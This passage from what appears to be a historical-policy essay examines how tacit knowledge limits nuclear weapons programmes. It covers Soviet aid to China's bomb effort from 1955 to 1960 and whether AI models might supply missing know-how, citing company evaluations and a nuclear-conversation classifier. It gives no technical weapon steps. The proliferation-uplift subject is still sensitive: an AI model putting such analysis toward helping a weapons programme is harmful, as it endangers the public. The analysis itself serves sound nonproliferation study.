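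MacKenzie and Spinardi also qualify their claim. People in later programmes know from earlier ones how hard the task is. Some of the necessary skills survive in civilian nuclear power and conventional military work, so they would not disappear with the weapon designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi also do not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly. The Nth Country Experiment supports these qualifications, because its physicists produced a design without learning anything directly from experienced designers. If the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons were lost, people could probably recover a basic concept in a few years, but they would need longer to replace the factories and the staff who had run them.

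For this reason Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, prefers the term "unmaking" a weapons complex. Losing tacit knowledge is one part of that process, but the materials, the institutions and the importance people attach to the weapons would have to go too. His term seems more accurate than "uninvention", which suggests that knowledge alone keeps the weapons in existence.

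### How much delay missing know-how causes

Dennis takes much of his evidence from MacKenzie and Spinardi, so his view that missing tacit knowledge slows a programme does not independently support theirs. But he usefully concludes that if a programme has to learn by trial and error, other governments gain time for diplomacy or sanctions.

Iran's centrifuge programme suffered one such delay. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, recounts that Iranian centrifuges kept destroying themselves although the engineers had the materials and a good deal of written information. They eventually found that technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands, and that traces of sweat were enough to unbalance the machines. Carrigan thinks the mistake probably delayed them by weeks. A plant can run into many such problems, so the total delay may be large even if each one is short. But the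 Iranians found the cause by themselves, and this piece of tacit knowledge became explicit once the head of their atomic energy organisation explained it on television.

Governments can learn faster by sending people to work with those who already have the know-how. According to Carrigan, nearly all successful programmes began this way, with states sending some of their own scientists to foreign laboratories, often under a civilian programme, and then bringing them home. South Africa sent five future laboratory heads to Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Successful states almost never recruited foreigners for important work, and there was no exodus of unemployed Soviet weapon scientists to would-be nuclear states after 1991, though Western governments had feared one. Iran and China may be exceptions. Dennis cites reports that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapon scientist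 to teach specialised work, and Soviet specialists lectured on bomb design in China.

Most of the apparent conflict in the evidence comes from treating different tasks as one. A few capable physicists can work out a basic design on paper from public sources, as the Livermore result strongly suggests. Turning that design into a device a government can rely on takes hundreds or thousands of people with practical skills, as the British, French and American staff numbers show. Running the plants that supply the material takes additional people. It is still uncertain how much time a beginner could save by accepting a crude, unreliable weapon, because the designers who testified never had to work that way.

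Frank made a similar point when he briefed officials on the experiment. After the war, many people believed in an atomic secret that could be passed to another country on a few sheets of paper. He granted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but said most technical people would consider knowledge and understanding much harder to transfer.

### Whether AI models supply the missing know-how

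AI models have reopened the question because, unlike a library, they can explain a passage, answer follow-up questions and suggest why something has gone wrong, which is part of what an experienced colleague does. They can also pass on a practical tip like the one from Iran, if somebody has written it down. They are less helpful with skills that nobody has recorded, or that depend on seeing and handling the object.

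An AI model would probably have saved the three Livermore physicists some reading and calculation on a basic design, but they managed that part of a programme part-time in the 1960s. Help with the plants and workshops would matter more, and there is little published evidence about it.

The AI companies have said little in public, largely because of secrecy. OpenAI wrote in its February 2025 safety report for its deep research tool that it had used no classified information in its tests, which limited its ability to assess nuclear risks, and that a full evaluation would require cooperation with the U.S. Department of Energy. Anthropic leaves such testing to the department's NNSA and said in its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 that it does not publish the results. In August 2025, Anthropic and the NNSA announced that they had developed a filter that told worrying nuclear conversations from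 harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. They evidently think the risk deserves precautions, but the filter's accuracy does not measure how much a model could help someone who got past it.

Outside experts have focused more on the use of AI in existing arsenals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists in Washington that February. Participants thought AI could automate parts of nuclear weapons research, particularly those with a lot of accumulated data, such as simulations of explosions and the ageing of weapons. Most of those data belong to states that already have nuclear weapons, so this would help them more than newcomers. Participants also thought a wide range of people could misuse AI systems more easily than fissile material, even with safeguards in place. This judgement concerns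 access and does not establish how useful the systems would be to someone trying to build a weapon.

One controlled trial, in biology, has measured whether AI models help beginners with practical laboratory work. Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026 on 153 novices, some of whom had AI models from mid-2025 while the others had only the internet. Four people (5.2%) in the group with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, against five (6.6%) in the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction, so it does not prove that the models were useless.

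The result fits what MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect, because most participants had trouble carrying out the work rather than finding out what to do. But it can't settle the nuclear question. A novice at a laboratory bench can obtain the equipment and repeat a failed step, while a nuclear programme needs fissile material and large plants before much of its practical work can begin. A government would also give a model to trained engineers working in teams. They could ask better questions and recognise a wrong answer, so they might gain more from it than a novice does. And the trial tested models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those available now.

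## What the archives show the Soviet Union gave China, 1955 to 1959

China and the Soviet Union signed six nuclear agreements between January 1955 and September 1958. Together they covered almost every stage of a weapon programme, from prospecting for ore to testing a bomb, and provided for equipment, material, documents and experienced people. Much of this was trade. The Soviet Union sold China the equipment for its enrichment plant, for example, and China exported uranium in return.

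Shen and Xia give the main account, drawing on Chinese and Russian archives, memoirs, and interviews with participants. For the terms of the 1957 accord, they cite the official history of China's nuclear industry and biographical works on the officials involved, not the agreement itself. Ichikawa (2019), in *Reconsidering “Eternal Brotherhood”*, adds letters from the heads of the Soviet nuclear industry and the recollections of specialists who went to China. The table combines the two studies.

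| Agreement | What the Soviet Union promised | What it delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium, 20 January 1955 | Joint surveys, with technology and equipment for mining | Geologists, who began work soon afterwards |
| Nuclear physics, 27 April 1955 | A research reactor, a cyclotron, fuel and training | The reactor and cyclotron, in 1958, and training in both countries |
| Uranium (revised terms), August 1956 | Experts and equipment sales, with China managing the mines | Experts, including 43 geologists in 1958 |
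| Nuclear industry, 17 August 1956 | Help in building plants and laboratories | An enrichment plant close to completion, but only the beginnings of a plutonium reactor |
| New defence technology, 15 October 1957 (the 1957 accord) | A teaching model with drawings, enrichment equipment, uranium hexafluoride, missiles, and help with a test site | Enrichment equipment, missiles, lectures on the bomb and help with the test site, but no teaching model |
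| Nuclear industry, 29 September 1958 | Detailed terms for each project, with completion in 1959 or 1960 | 9 of the 30 projects promised under the agreements, by September 1960 |

Some of the published dates conflict. Shen and Xia date the first uranium agreement to 20 January 1955 in their narrative but to 1954 in their list of the six. The narrative is right, because a Chinese letter of August 1956 gives the same date. Austin Jersild, a historian at Old Dominion University, quotes the letter in the Wilson Center's *Sharing the Bomb among Friends*. Shen and Xia also put the handover of the research reactor in September 1957, but the newspaper report they cite appeared on 28 September 1958. The official Chinese history, which Ichikawa follows, dates the reactor's first sustained chain reaction to 13 June 1958 and the handover ceremony to 27 September that year.

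Ichikawa dates the secret agreement on the teaching model to 15 May 1957, while other historians date it to October. October is much more likely, because China was still asking for help with the bomb in June and July.

### Uranium prospecting

Chinese geologists had already made good progress in their search for uranium in Liaoning and Guangxi provinces when the Soviet teams arrived, and Soviet help sped it up. The 1955 agreement made China responsible for mining. China would keep as much uranium as it needed and sell the surplus to the Soviet Union.

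In July 1956 Moscow proposed new terms, which historians describe differently. According to Shen and Xia, China took over the management of prospecting and mining, while the Soviet Union withdrew its investment but left its experts in place. Jersild, using papers from the same Foreign Ministry file, writes that the original agreement reserved the uranium for China's own needs and that the revision allowed exports. The revision may have changed both management and sales, but the accounts still disagree about whether the original agreement allowed any exports.

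### Civilian aid and the weapon programme

Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, had suggested giving China a research reactor as early as April 1954. He and Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister responsible for the nuclear industry, proposed a reactor of up to 5 megawatts, a cyclotron and a smaller accelerator. The reactor China received under the April 1955 agreement was larger, at 7 megawatts. Soviet engineers did the initial design, Chinese engineers prepared the construction drawings, and the reactor was built at Tuoli, on the outskirts of Beijing.

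Kurchatov and Malyshev wrote that even the most powerful equipment they proposed would yield no more than 5 grams of plutonium a day. At that rate, China would have needed more than four years to produce 8 kilograms, the IAEA's significant quantity. The reactor was therefore a poor source of bomb material but useful for training. Soviet specialists supervised experiments on it and helped their Chinese colleagues obtain a small amount of plutonium.

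Chinese physicists also trained at the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, which eleven socialist countries founded in March 1956. The Soviet Union paid half of the institute's costs and China paid a fifth. Dubna had the largest particle accelerator of its type in the world, and its rules gave every member state access to the research results. Wang Ganchang, a leading Chinese physicist, worked there from 1956 to 1960 and became its vice-director. He recalled that when the Chinese scientists did not know something, their Soviet colleagues told them.

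China's leaders intended from the start to use Soviet help to build a bomb, though both governments called the help peaceful. Mao told the Indian prime minister in October 1954 that China had just begun research on one. The party leadership approved the weapon programme on 15 January 1955, two days before Moscow publicly offered China civilian nuclear aid. At the meeting, Mao gave Soviet assistance as a reason the programme had to succeed. In a speech to the State Council, China's cabinet, on 31 January, Premier Zhou Enlai proposed a signature campaign against the use of atomic weapons, but also said it was "not very hard" to master them, since China had Soviet help.

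The Soviet government almost certainly understood that China wanted help towards a bomb. Ivan Arkhipov, the chief Soviet adviser in China, wrote in his memoirs that Chinese officials repeatedly told him they were less interested in peaceful uses than in learning how to extract material for a bomb. Moscow did not respond. A former head of the physics institute in Beijing told Shen that the documents China received before the 1957 accord never mentioned weapons. The aid was therefore civilian on paper, but its recipients could still use the training for other purposes. Zhou Guangzhao, a theorist who praised the free discussion at Dubna, later became deputy director of the theoretical division at China's nuclear weapons academy, according to *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024).

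In August 1958 the ministry in charge of the nuclear industry put military use first and peaceful use second in its plan, and Zhou Enlai approved it.

### Plants for fissile material

The August 1956 agreement went beyond research and committed the Soviet Union to helping China build the industry that would produce fissile material. Soviet specialists chose sites with the Chinese, did the preliminary and most important design work, and installed and adjusted equipment. Chinese engineers did the auxiliary design and the construction.

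China caused some of the early delay. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who led its work on advanced weapons, wrote to Zhou Enlai in July 1957 that China had not yet settled its plans for the industry. The least clear point was what to do after producing enriched uranium. A month later China's Foreign Ministry asked Moscow to hold back the equipment until the two sides had revised the agreement. Chinese accounts of incomplete Soviet aid rarely discuss this request at length.

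According to Shen and Xia, nine of the 30 industrial projects were complete in September 1960, just after the last specialists had left. The mechanical designs were finished or nearly finished for 16 projects and the equipment for 13, so China had designs for some plants that it could not equip.

When Soviet support ended, work on the uranium route to fissile material was also much further along than work on the plutonium route. According to the official Chinese history, as Ichikawa quotes it, the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was "basically completed". At the plutonium reactor, workers had only dug the foundations and begun pouring concrete, and no decision had been made on the reprocessing plant. Ichikawa thinks this partly explains why China gave priority to uranium bombs. That seems a good explanation, since choosing plutonium would have meant giving up the plant on which Soviet help had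 achieved most. But Lanzhou produced its first weapons-grade uranium more than three years after the support ended, so "basically completed" did not mean ready to run.

The Soviet Union supplied some of Lanzhou's technology as finished machines. Evgeny Negin, a Soviet bomb designer, and his co-author Yuri Smirnov wrote that China received gaseous diffusion equipment and an electromagnetic separator with 250 tonnes of magnets, which engineers had dismantled at Kurchatov's institute in Moscow. The official Chinese history does not describe these deliveries, but Ichikawa noticed that one of its photographs shows an isotope separator very like a Soviet diffusion machine, which supports Negin and Smirnov's account.

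### The 1957 accord

China had more trouble getting help with missiles. Unlike a research reactor, a missile had no plausible civilian purpose, and in August 1956 the Soviet Union was seeking a ban on nuclear tests. When China asked for comprehensive help that month, Moscow offered training, which Nie found very disappointing. An agreement in March 1957 added five specialists, two samples of the R-1 (a copy of the German V-2 rocket) and places for 50 students, but this did not satisfy China's needs either.

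The Soviet position changed in July 1957. In September Nie led a delegation of more than 40 people, including 21 specialists and professors, to Moscow. After about a week the Soviet side produced a draft agreement, and Mikhail Pervukhin, the Soviet official in charge, told Nie that Moscow had never offered one like it before. Chinese defence officials concluded that it met all of China's needs, and the two governments signed it on 15 October.

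The teaching model would have saved Chinese designers from working out a first bomb themselves. Zhang says the accord also promised a sample of a boosted bomb, a fission weapon that uses some fusion to increase its power. With the enrichment equipment and the uranium hexafluoride, Lanzhou could have started operating before China's own conversion plant was ready. Shen and Xia do not mention any delivery of the hexafluoride.

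In Jersild's transcripts of working meetings in September and October 1957, Wang Yi of the army's General Staff said the "best alternative" would be for the Soviet Union simply to provide a guided missile that could carry an atomic bomb. Qian Xuesen, who led the missile specialists and had trained in California, asked about the weaknesses of Soviet designs. In practice, Chinese officials were glad to import a finished product, though they often spoke of self-reliance.

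China received missiles quickly. Two trains with 60 wagons of R-2 missiles and equipment reached the Chinese border in December 1957, and 103 Soviet specialists were to spend three months teaching soldiers to use them. By July 1958, 1,357 Chinese soldiers had completed the training. The R-2 was an improved R-1 that the Soviet army had already retired, and Qian described it to the soldiers as a teaching tool that would save them from detours. Four sets of surface-to-air missiles and 95 specialists followed late in 1958. One of the units these specialists trained shot down a Taiwanese reconnaissance aircraft over Beijing in October 1959.

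China also prepared for the teaching model. According to Zhang, it set up a nuclear weapons institute in Beijing in 1958 to receive and study the Soviet data. Soviet officials asked for a special storeroom, found its security inadequate, and eventually approved an improved one. According to a Russian oral history, the model and its documents sat in guarded railway wagons for about half a year while officials waited for an order to send them. The order never came, and the Soviet Union withdrew its promise to supply the model in June 1959.

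### How many specialists went, and how many Chinese they trained

Three figures exist for the number of Soviet specialists, and they probably count different groups. Yuan Chenglong, a former vice-minister, recalled that more than 1,000 had worked in the ministry that ran the nuclear industry. A Russian source gives 640 for the nuclear programme. The Chinese scholars Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng count 233 between July 1955 and the end of 1959, but they include only those who helped with the initial design and construction of nuclear plants.

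The smallest figure leaves out geologists, research physicists and the lecturers on bomb design. In 1958 alone, the Soviet nuclear administration sent 111 experts, and another 43 people came to prospect for uranium. A total of several hundred over the whole period is therefore plausible. Yuan's figure comes from memory and may include people who came briefly to install a machine, or who came twice. The missile instructors worked with the armed forces and probably do not appear in any of the three counts.

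Liu and Liu also report that some 260 Chinese trained in nuclear engineering and design, in China or the Soviet Union. That figure can't include everyone who learned from Soviet specialists. In January 1955 Zhou Enlai thought the programme needed at least 300 to 500 specialists. In April 1956 the party leadership ordered the transfer of 2,462 university graduates, 760 technical school graduates, 1,895 officials and technical staff, and 5,055 workers to study and work under Soviet guidance, which suggests that most learned on the job. Several hundred foreign specialists could not have built a nuclear industry without the roughly 10,000 people China supplied to work alongside them.

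Evgeny Vorobyev, a close colleague of Kurchatov, arrived at the physics institute in Beijing, later renamed the Institute of Atomic Energy, in May 1957 with about a dozen specialists. Shen and Xia write that the institute had about 60 nuclear physicists when he arrived and 6,000 when he left in November 1959. They cite Shen's interview with a former head of the institute, an unpublished history of it, and Negin and Smirnov, who had heard Vorobyev's recollections in person. The institute clearly grew very fast, but 6,000 nuclear physicists is hard to believe. Under the 1956 order, fewer than 2,500 university graduates had been found for the entire programme, and two and a half years is too short to train thousands more. The later figure probably includes technicians and other staff, while the earlier one covers only physicists.

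### What the specialists could not disclose

Before a group of lecturers left for China in 1958, Nikolai Pavlov, a senior official in the Soviet nuclear ministry, told them that the Chinese wanted to produce the atomic bomb "and we should tell them how to do it". But their orders allowed each lecturer to discuss only the part of a 1951 bomb he had been responsible for, and Soviet leaders refused a proposal to share a more advanced design. Listeners could still learn a great deal, but limiting each lecturer to his own part made it harder to find out how the parts affected one another.

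Negin's group of bomb specialists left for China on 18 June 1958 and went home on 2 August, according to Ichikawa. The Nuclear Museum says Negin's delegation left Beijing after Khrushchev decided in May 1959 to stop sharing atomic secrets. Ichikawa's dates are more reliable because they come from an article that Negin wrote himself. If they are right, the lectures on the bomb lasted less than seven weeks. Negin and Smirnov thought the mission had done almost all its work before it returned, but admitted that some things remained a mystery to the Chinese.

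Other advisers held back because they did not know what they could disclose. A 1957 report to the Soviet leadership described several who had gone to China as teachers without being briefed on this. Fearing punishment, they "sank into passiveness" or repeated what their hosts had already read in the newspapers. Vorobyev wanted to answer his Chinese colleagues' questions but had to protect the secrets of Soviet nuclear submarines. Moscow had refused to share those secrets when it negotiated the 1957 accord.

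The Soviet Union also withheld help with the hydrogen bomb. Zhang recounts that Liu Jie, a minister who had helped negotiate the accord, asked the leader of the Soviet experts how a hydrogen bomb differed from an atomic bomb. None of the answers satisfied Liu, and he concluded that China would have to work it out alone. Even so, Chinese designers began their hydrogen bomb research in 1963 with the Soviet boosted design, though some of the data were missing and nobody has established how they obtained it. After about a year they decided that the design would not lead to a hydrogen bomb.

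The rules became stricter as relations worsened. Nie dated the change to the second half of 1958, after China had shelled the Taiwan-held island of Jinmen without consulting Moscow. When the missile expert Aleksandr Savelev left for China in autumn 1959, his commander told him to lecture only on equipment China already had, and to check with Moscow when in doubt.

Khrushchev later denied that there had been any limits. He told a visiting Japanese politician on 3 October 1964, less than two weeks before China's test, that the Soviet Union had given China everything it asked for and kept no secrets. The orders to the lecturers show that this was untrue. Liu and Liu, who teach at China's National University of Defense Technology, also found that China received advanced technology for its research reactor but not for the gaseous diffusion plant or its barriers. *China's Nuclear Programme*, which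 summarises their study, mentions other cases in which the Soviet Union failed to deliver or was vague about what it had supplied.

This finding is probably right, and so is Negin and Smirnov's report that China received diffusion machines, although the two seem to conflict. A country can import machines, even older ones, and run them without learning how to make the barriers inside. It then depends on its supplier for replacements, and may not notice this dependence until deliveries stop. Nie suspected that the Soviet Union wanted this kind of advantage, and that it offered China outdated equipment to copy so that the Soviet Union could stay well ahead.

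All of these witnesses had a reason to slant their accounts. Soviet officials could take credit for China's bomb by exaggerating their help, and the official Chinese history, published in 1987, celebrates self-reliance. The most convincing details are therefore those that go against a witness's interest, such as Negin's admission that mysteries remained and Nie's statement that Soviet help played a crucial role in starting and speeding up the work.

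### Why the Soviet Union helped

Shen and Xia attribute the aid mainly to Khrushchev's difficulties at home. When Khrushchev visited Beijing in October 1954, Mao said he was interested in nuclear weapons and hoped for Soviet help. This surprised Khrushchev, who advised Mao to spend the money on the economy and rely on Soviet protection. But Khrushchev was still competing to succeed Stalin, who had died the year before, and wanted Mao's support, so he offered a small research reactor as a compromise.

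In June 1957 Khrushchev defeated a group of senior colleagues who had threatened his leadership. He quickly sent a deputy, Anastas Mikoyan, to China to ask for Mao's view. Mikoyan met Mao on 5 July, and Mao backed Khrushchev. On 22 July Arkhipov told Nie that Moscow was willing to help with new defence technology. This was an abrupt change, since China had waited more than six months for an answer to its earlier requests. Shen and Xia "strongly believe" that Khrushchev decided personally to repay Mao. The timing fits, but they cite no document in which he gives this reason.

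The historian Viktor Gobarev, whose 1999 article Shen and Xia dispute, saw Khrushchev as the last romantic believer in world socialist revolution. He argued that Khrushchev gave China the technology because he considered it the Soviet Union's most important ally, and stopped when he realised that Mao might one day use the weapons against the Soviet Union. Ideological solidarity may well have made it easier for Khrushchev to agree, but it does not explain why he resisted Mao's request in 1954 and gave way three years later, when China was no more socialist than before. It is also hard to reconcile with the restrictions on the lecturers, which were in force in the summer of 1958, before the quarrel over Jinmen.

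Ichikawa's letters complicate both accounts. Kurchatov and Malyshev made their proposal six months before Khrushchev went to Beijing, and sent it to the premier, Georgy Malenkov, a rival of Khrushchev's. They argued that the United States was drawing on nuclear research in Western Europe and that the Soviet Union should build up research among its own allies. In a second letter, they and a colleague pointed to the uranium in China, Poland and Czechoslovakia. They also seem to have wanted contact with Chinese physicists, several of whom had studied under leading Western scientists. Ichikawa thinks they also hoped to strengthen the whole bloc's capacity for nuclear war, though the passage he quotes concerns only reactors and uranium.

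The civilian aid of 1955 was probably not just a favour to Mao. The Soviet Union offered similar help to several East European countries that January, and Khrushchev did not need the support of all their leaders as he needed Mao's. That need explains the 1957 accord much better than it explains the 1955 aid because, as far as the published record shows, Moscow promised no other ally a sample bomb that year.

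China also gave the Soviet Union diplomatic support. Beijing publicly backed the pause in nuclear tests that the Soviet Union proposed in December 1957, two months after the accord. By October 1960, after the aid had ended, it opposed a Soviet proposal for complete disarmament. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* treats this as an exchange of diplomatic support for technology. If so, the exchange was already breaking down in 1958, when, as Arkhipov remembered it, Moscow asked China to back another test ban proposal and got no reply.

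Liu and Liu call the transfer "an unwilling concession", and Shen and Xia agree. By 1958 Khrushchev was secure at home and had less reason to go on making concessions for Mao's support. China had obtained its most valuable promises during a short period when he needed its help, and it had no way to make him keep them afterwards.

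## What China did after the Soviet withdrawal, and how much time the help had saved

The Soviet Union withdrew its help for China's bomb programme in stages. It became less forthcoming in late 1958, refused in June 1959 to hand over the teaching model, and brought its last nuclear specialists home in August 1960. The withdrawal serves as a natural experiment because it removed one cause of the programme's progress while leaving most others in place. If the programme could only advance with foreign help, it should have stalled once the help ended.

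The Soviet withdrawal is only a rough test of how much the help mattered. The specialists left, but the machines they had installed and the people they had trained stayed in China. Chinese leaders also responded by giving the programme more staff and a higher priority, during a famine that would have slowed it anyway. The withdrawal is relevant to two questions that people often confuse: how long it delayed China's bomb test, and how much time the help received in the 1950s had already saved. Losing the help could have caused little delay even if receiving it had saved many years.

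### Why Khrushchev changed his mind

Khrushchev apparently still meant to keep his promise in the spring of 1958. On 24 April he wrote to Zhou Enlai that he had assigned a Soviet agency to supply the teaching model, and that it would act quickly. At a conference of communist parties in Moscow in November 1957, Mao had said that if half of mankind died in a nuclear war, the other half would survive and the whole world would become socialist. According to Shen and Xia, the speech shocked Khrushchev but did not affect the aid.

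The most serious quarrel began that summer, when China shelled Jinmen without consulting Moscow. The United States backed Taiwan, which held the island, so a local attack could have drawn in both superpowers. During the crisis the Soviet Union twice announced that its nuclear weapons protected China. Khrushchev had thus accepted some risk of war with the United States over a decision he had no part in. He complained to Mao in person that the Soviet Union, China's ally, did not know what China would do the next day.

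The crisis also led to a dispute over a captured missile. Taiwanese aircraft fired several Sidewinders, a new American heat-seeking air-to-air missile, and one landed without exploding. Soviet advisers told Moscow, which asked to examine it. The Chinese did not answer at first, then said they were studying it themselves. Khrushchev was so angry that he withdrew an offer of materials on the R-12, a Soviet intermediate-range missile. When the Chinese handed over the Sidewinder several months later, they had reassembled it badly and the heat sensor was missing. The Soviets suspected that the Chinese had lost or kept the sensor.

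Khrushchev then consulted Efim Slavsky, the minister in charge of the Soviet nuclear industry, and decided that China might still receive a sample R-12 but that he had to reconsider sending the teaching model. If relations did not improve, he wanted China to master nuclear technology as late as possible. Soviet officials nevertheless told the Chinese in October 1958 that the model would come.

Meanwhile, China was unhappy that the Soviet Union was negotiating a nuclear test ban with the United States and Britain in Geneva. Arkhipov, the Soviet adviser, recalled that Moscow asked China in 1959 what it thought about the spread of nuclear weapons. The Chinese replied that they expected the Soviet Union to honour its agreements and supply equipment for the "final products".

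Shen and Xia call the shelling of Jinmen the straw that broke the camel's back. The sequence of events supports them, though their account of the Sidewinder affair relies on Khrushchev's memoirs, and he had good reason to blame the Chinese. The Geneva talks better explain why Khrushchev finally refused in June 1959, when the Chinese had just asked for the model again and he expected a summit with Western leaders soon.

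### The letter of 20 June 1959

The Soviet party leadership approved the letter on 20 June, when a Chinese delegation was about to leave for Moscow, and an embassy official gave it to Zhou Enlai on 26 June. In it, the Soviet leaders warned that Western governments might wreck the talks if they learned that China was receiving a sample weapon and design data. They proposed to wait about two years and then decide jointly what to do. They did not expect the wait to set China back, since Soviet experts in China thought the country would need at least two years to produce fissile material and would have no use for the design data until then.

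The Soviet leaders added in the letter that if they signed a permanent test ban, a Chinese test would give Western countries grounds to abandon it. China could therefore expect the model only if the talks failed, so the delay could become permanent. In return, the Soviet leaders repeated that their nuclear weapons would protect the whole socialist camp, which was the arrangement Mao had been trying to escape.

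The Soviet leaders also offered to concentrate their specialists on China's nuclear industry, including the production of fissile material. This was a strange choice if they wanted to prevent a Chinese bomb, because they withheld a design that China might work out by itself but kept helping with the plants, which were much harder to replace. Shen and Xia think Khrushchev meant the refusal only as a warning. In February 1959, while he was still angry about the Sidewinder, his government had agreed to sell the Chinese navy five types of vessel and two types of missile. In September it sent six more defence specialists to China. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the refusal a "blunder" that came too late to stop the Chinese project and left Moscow without leverage.

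China's leaders continued the programme despite the letter. At a party conference in July 1959, Zhou told the officials in charge that China would start from scratch, on its own, and planned to build the bomb in eight years. They later code-named the first bomb 596, after the letter's date of June 1959.

### The withdrawal and the unfinished projects

After Khrushchev and Mao quarrelled in October 1959, Soviet officials put off or refused nearly every Chinese request on nuclear weapons. In March 1960 the party secretariat in Moscow tightened the rules on what Soviet scientists could discuss abroad. The Soviet Union began recalling its specialists that June, starting at the Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing. On 6 July eight specialists at the institute that designed nuclear plants received orders to go home, and two days later the five in charge of installing equipment at Lanzhou left.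 The last specialists in the nuclear industry had gone by 23 August. They took important blueprints with them, although some left documents for their Chinese colleagues.

By then the Chinese leaders expected little more from Moscow. On 3 July Nie Rongzhen wrote to Mao that the Soviet Union had already closed off its defence technology. He advised against pressing for help, because repeated requests made China look desperate. Instead, he wanted China to collect much more scientific and technical information from capitalist countries. Zhou added that it should buy what it could from the West and obtain the rest "through other means". On 18 July Mao said that if Khrushchev had given China the technology, the debt would have been hard to repay.

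Shen and Xia give the state of the 30 promised industrial projects in September 1960:

| Measure | Finished or nearly finished | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Whole project | 9 (all complete) | 21 |
| Design | 16 | 14 |
| Equipment | 13 | 17 |

China had to shut down nine of the unfinished projects entirely because it lacked Soviet equipment and materials. It could presumably continue the other 12 in some form. The 14 projects without finished designs probably include some of the nine that closed. Even a finished design was not always enough, because Chinese engineers had not yet mastered the key technologies and often had to restart projects from the beginning.

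The break also created a new danger, because the Soviet Union had helped to build the Chinese nuclear complex and knew where every site was. According to the Nuclear Museum, Beijing feared an attack and ordered a secret new centre for weapons design at Zitong, with many of its buildings underground. The new centre must have used workers and materials that the existing programme also needed.

### How China reorganised the programme

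Zhou told the ministry in charge of the nuclear industry to cut some of its projects and concentrate on the most urgent problems. Counting from 1959, the ministry aimed to make a breakthrough in three years, master the technology in five and have a stock of atomic bombs in eight.

In July 1961 the party leadership ordered other parts of the government to give up people and facilities. The nuclear ministry was to receive 86 senior scientists and engineers, 14 directors and party secretaries for factories and mines, and 78 other officials. The Coal Ministry had to supply an experienced team for sinking mine shafts, and the Health Ministry about 50 doctors and medical researchers. Certain factories had to put the programme's orders first. These transfers were much smaller than the one in 1956, when the leadership assigned roughly 10,000 people. By 1961 the programme evidently needed experienced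 people more than additional workers.

In November 1962 the leadership went further and, according to Zhang, set up a special commission of 15 members to speed up the first test. Zhou headed it, with seven vice-premiers and seven ministers under him. With half the cabinet on it, the commission could order other ministries to provide scarce equipment that a single ministry had to bargain for.

*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, an article that plays down the Soviet contribution, gives most of the credit to this kind of management. It praises Nie for leaving daily technical decisions to the scientists and for protecting them with rules known as the Fourteen Articles on Scientific Work. Good management may well have kept the programme going after 1960. But good managers could do more with a partly equipped diffusion plant than with an empty site, so their success does not show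 that the equipment was unimportant.

### Why uranium came first

China had been working on both uranium and plutonium. In April 1960, according to *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, it decided to concentrate on uranium, mainly because the reactor project at Jiuquan had made little progress. *China's Historical Plutonium Production (2021)* records that planners put the uranium enrichment plant near Lanzhou on a site originally meant for an aircraft factory.

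China chose uranium that April, while Soviet engineers were still installing equipment at Lanzhou, so their departure did not prompt the choice. China took the route on which Soviet help had brought it furthest, and the engineers' departure three months later gave it another reason to put the plutonium work aside.

American analysts had assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as the first bombs of the four earlier nuclear powers had. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Lanzhou Nuclear Fuel Complex*, uranium in the test debris showed them that Lanzhou had started working sooner than they expected. Soviet help had made the uranium route practical for China.

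### Which strand set the date of the test

The Lanzhou plant was nearly complete when its Soviet installers left, but it produced no weapons-grade uranium until 14 January 1964, three and a half years later. China had to make the plant's raw material, uranium hexafluoride gas, because the Soviet Union had not delivered the supply it had promised for early operation. The staff also had to learn to run the plant through a series of trials, and they began full operation only once they understood each part of the process.

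Designers at the Beijing nuclear weapons institute began research on an atomic bomb in early 1960. In March 1963 Deng Jiaxian, the head of the institute's theoretical division, submitted a preliminary theoretical design, and part of his division then moved on to the hydrogen bomb. The design had taken a little over three years. This was slightly longer than it took the three physicists in Livermore's Nth Country Experiment, who did not have to produce a design that real factories could build.

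The theoretical design was therefore ready ten months before the first weapons-grade uranium. Engineers still had to turn it into a device, and accounts of the theoretical work do not show when they finished. Construction of the test site began in April 1960 and took about four years, so the site was ready at about the same time as the uranium.

Fissile material set the earliest possible date for the test. Zhang writes that Lanzhou needed a few more months after January 1964 to produce enough. China therefore could not have held the test much before the summer, however good its design was. This fits Robichaud's view that fissile material is the limiting factor, but Lanzhou was short of material partly because China lacked know-how and a gas it had expected to import.

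Politics and the weather decided the timing of the test. On 21 September 1964 Zhou wrote to Mao that the test could take place between mid-October and early November, with at least 20 days of preparation, or wait until the following spring, or longer if strategy required it. Some leaders worried that a test would alert the United States and the Soviet Union before China had any weapons it could use to deter an attack. Mao decided to go ahead, reasoning that a bomb meant to frighten others was better shown early. On 11 October Zhou let the commanders at the site choose a day between the 15th and the 20th, depending on the weather.

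The Soviet leaders had therefore been right that China would not need the design data straight away. Losing the teaching model mattered less than losing the specialists and supplies at Lanzhou. The model would have saved the designers a good deal of work and might have let them start on the hydrogen bomb sooner, but it would probably not have brought the first test forward by much, because they would still have had to wait for the uranium.

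### What people had forecast

Forecasts from the time can also help judge the effect of the break, but only if they predicted the same thing that later happened, and most did not.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| American intelligence, May 1958 | The Soviet Union might place nuclear weapons in China by 1962, under Soviet control | It did not |
| Mao, June 1958 | Atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles in ten years | Atomic test after 6 years 4 months, hydrogen bomb test after 8 years 6 months, the missiles later than forecast |
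| Soviet leadership, June 1959 | Fissile material in two years at the earliest | Weapons-grade uranium after 4 years 7 months |
| Zhou Enlai, July 1959 | An atomic bomb in eight years | First test after 5 years 3 months |
| Liu Jie, minister for the nuclear industry, November 1964 | A hydrogen bomb in three to five years | First test after 2 years 2 months |

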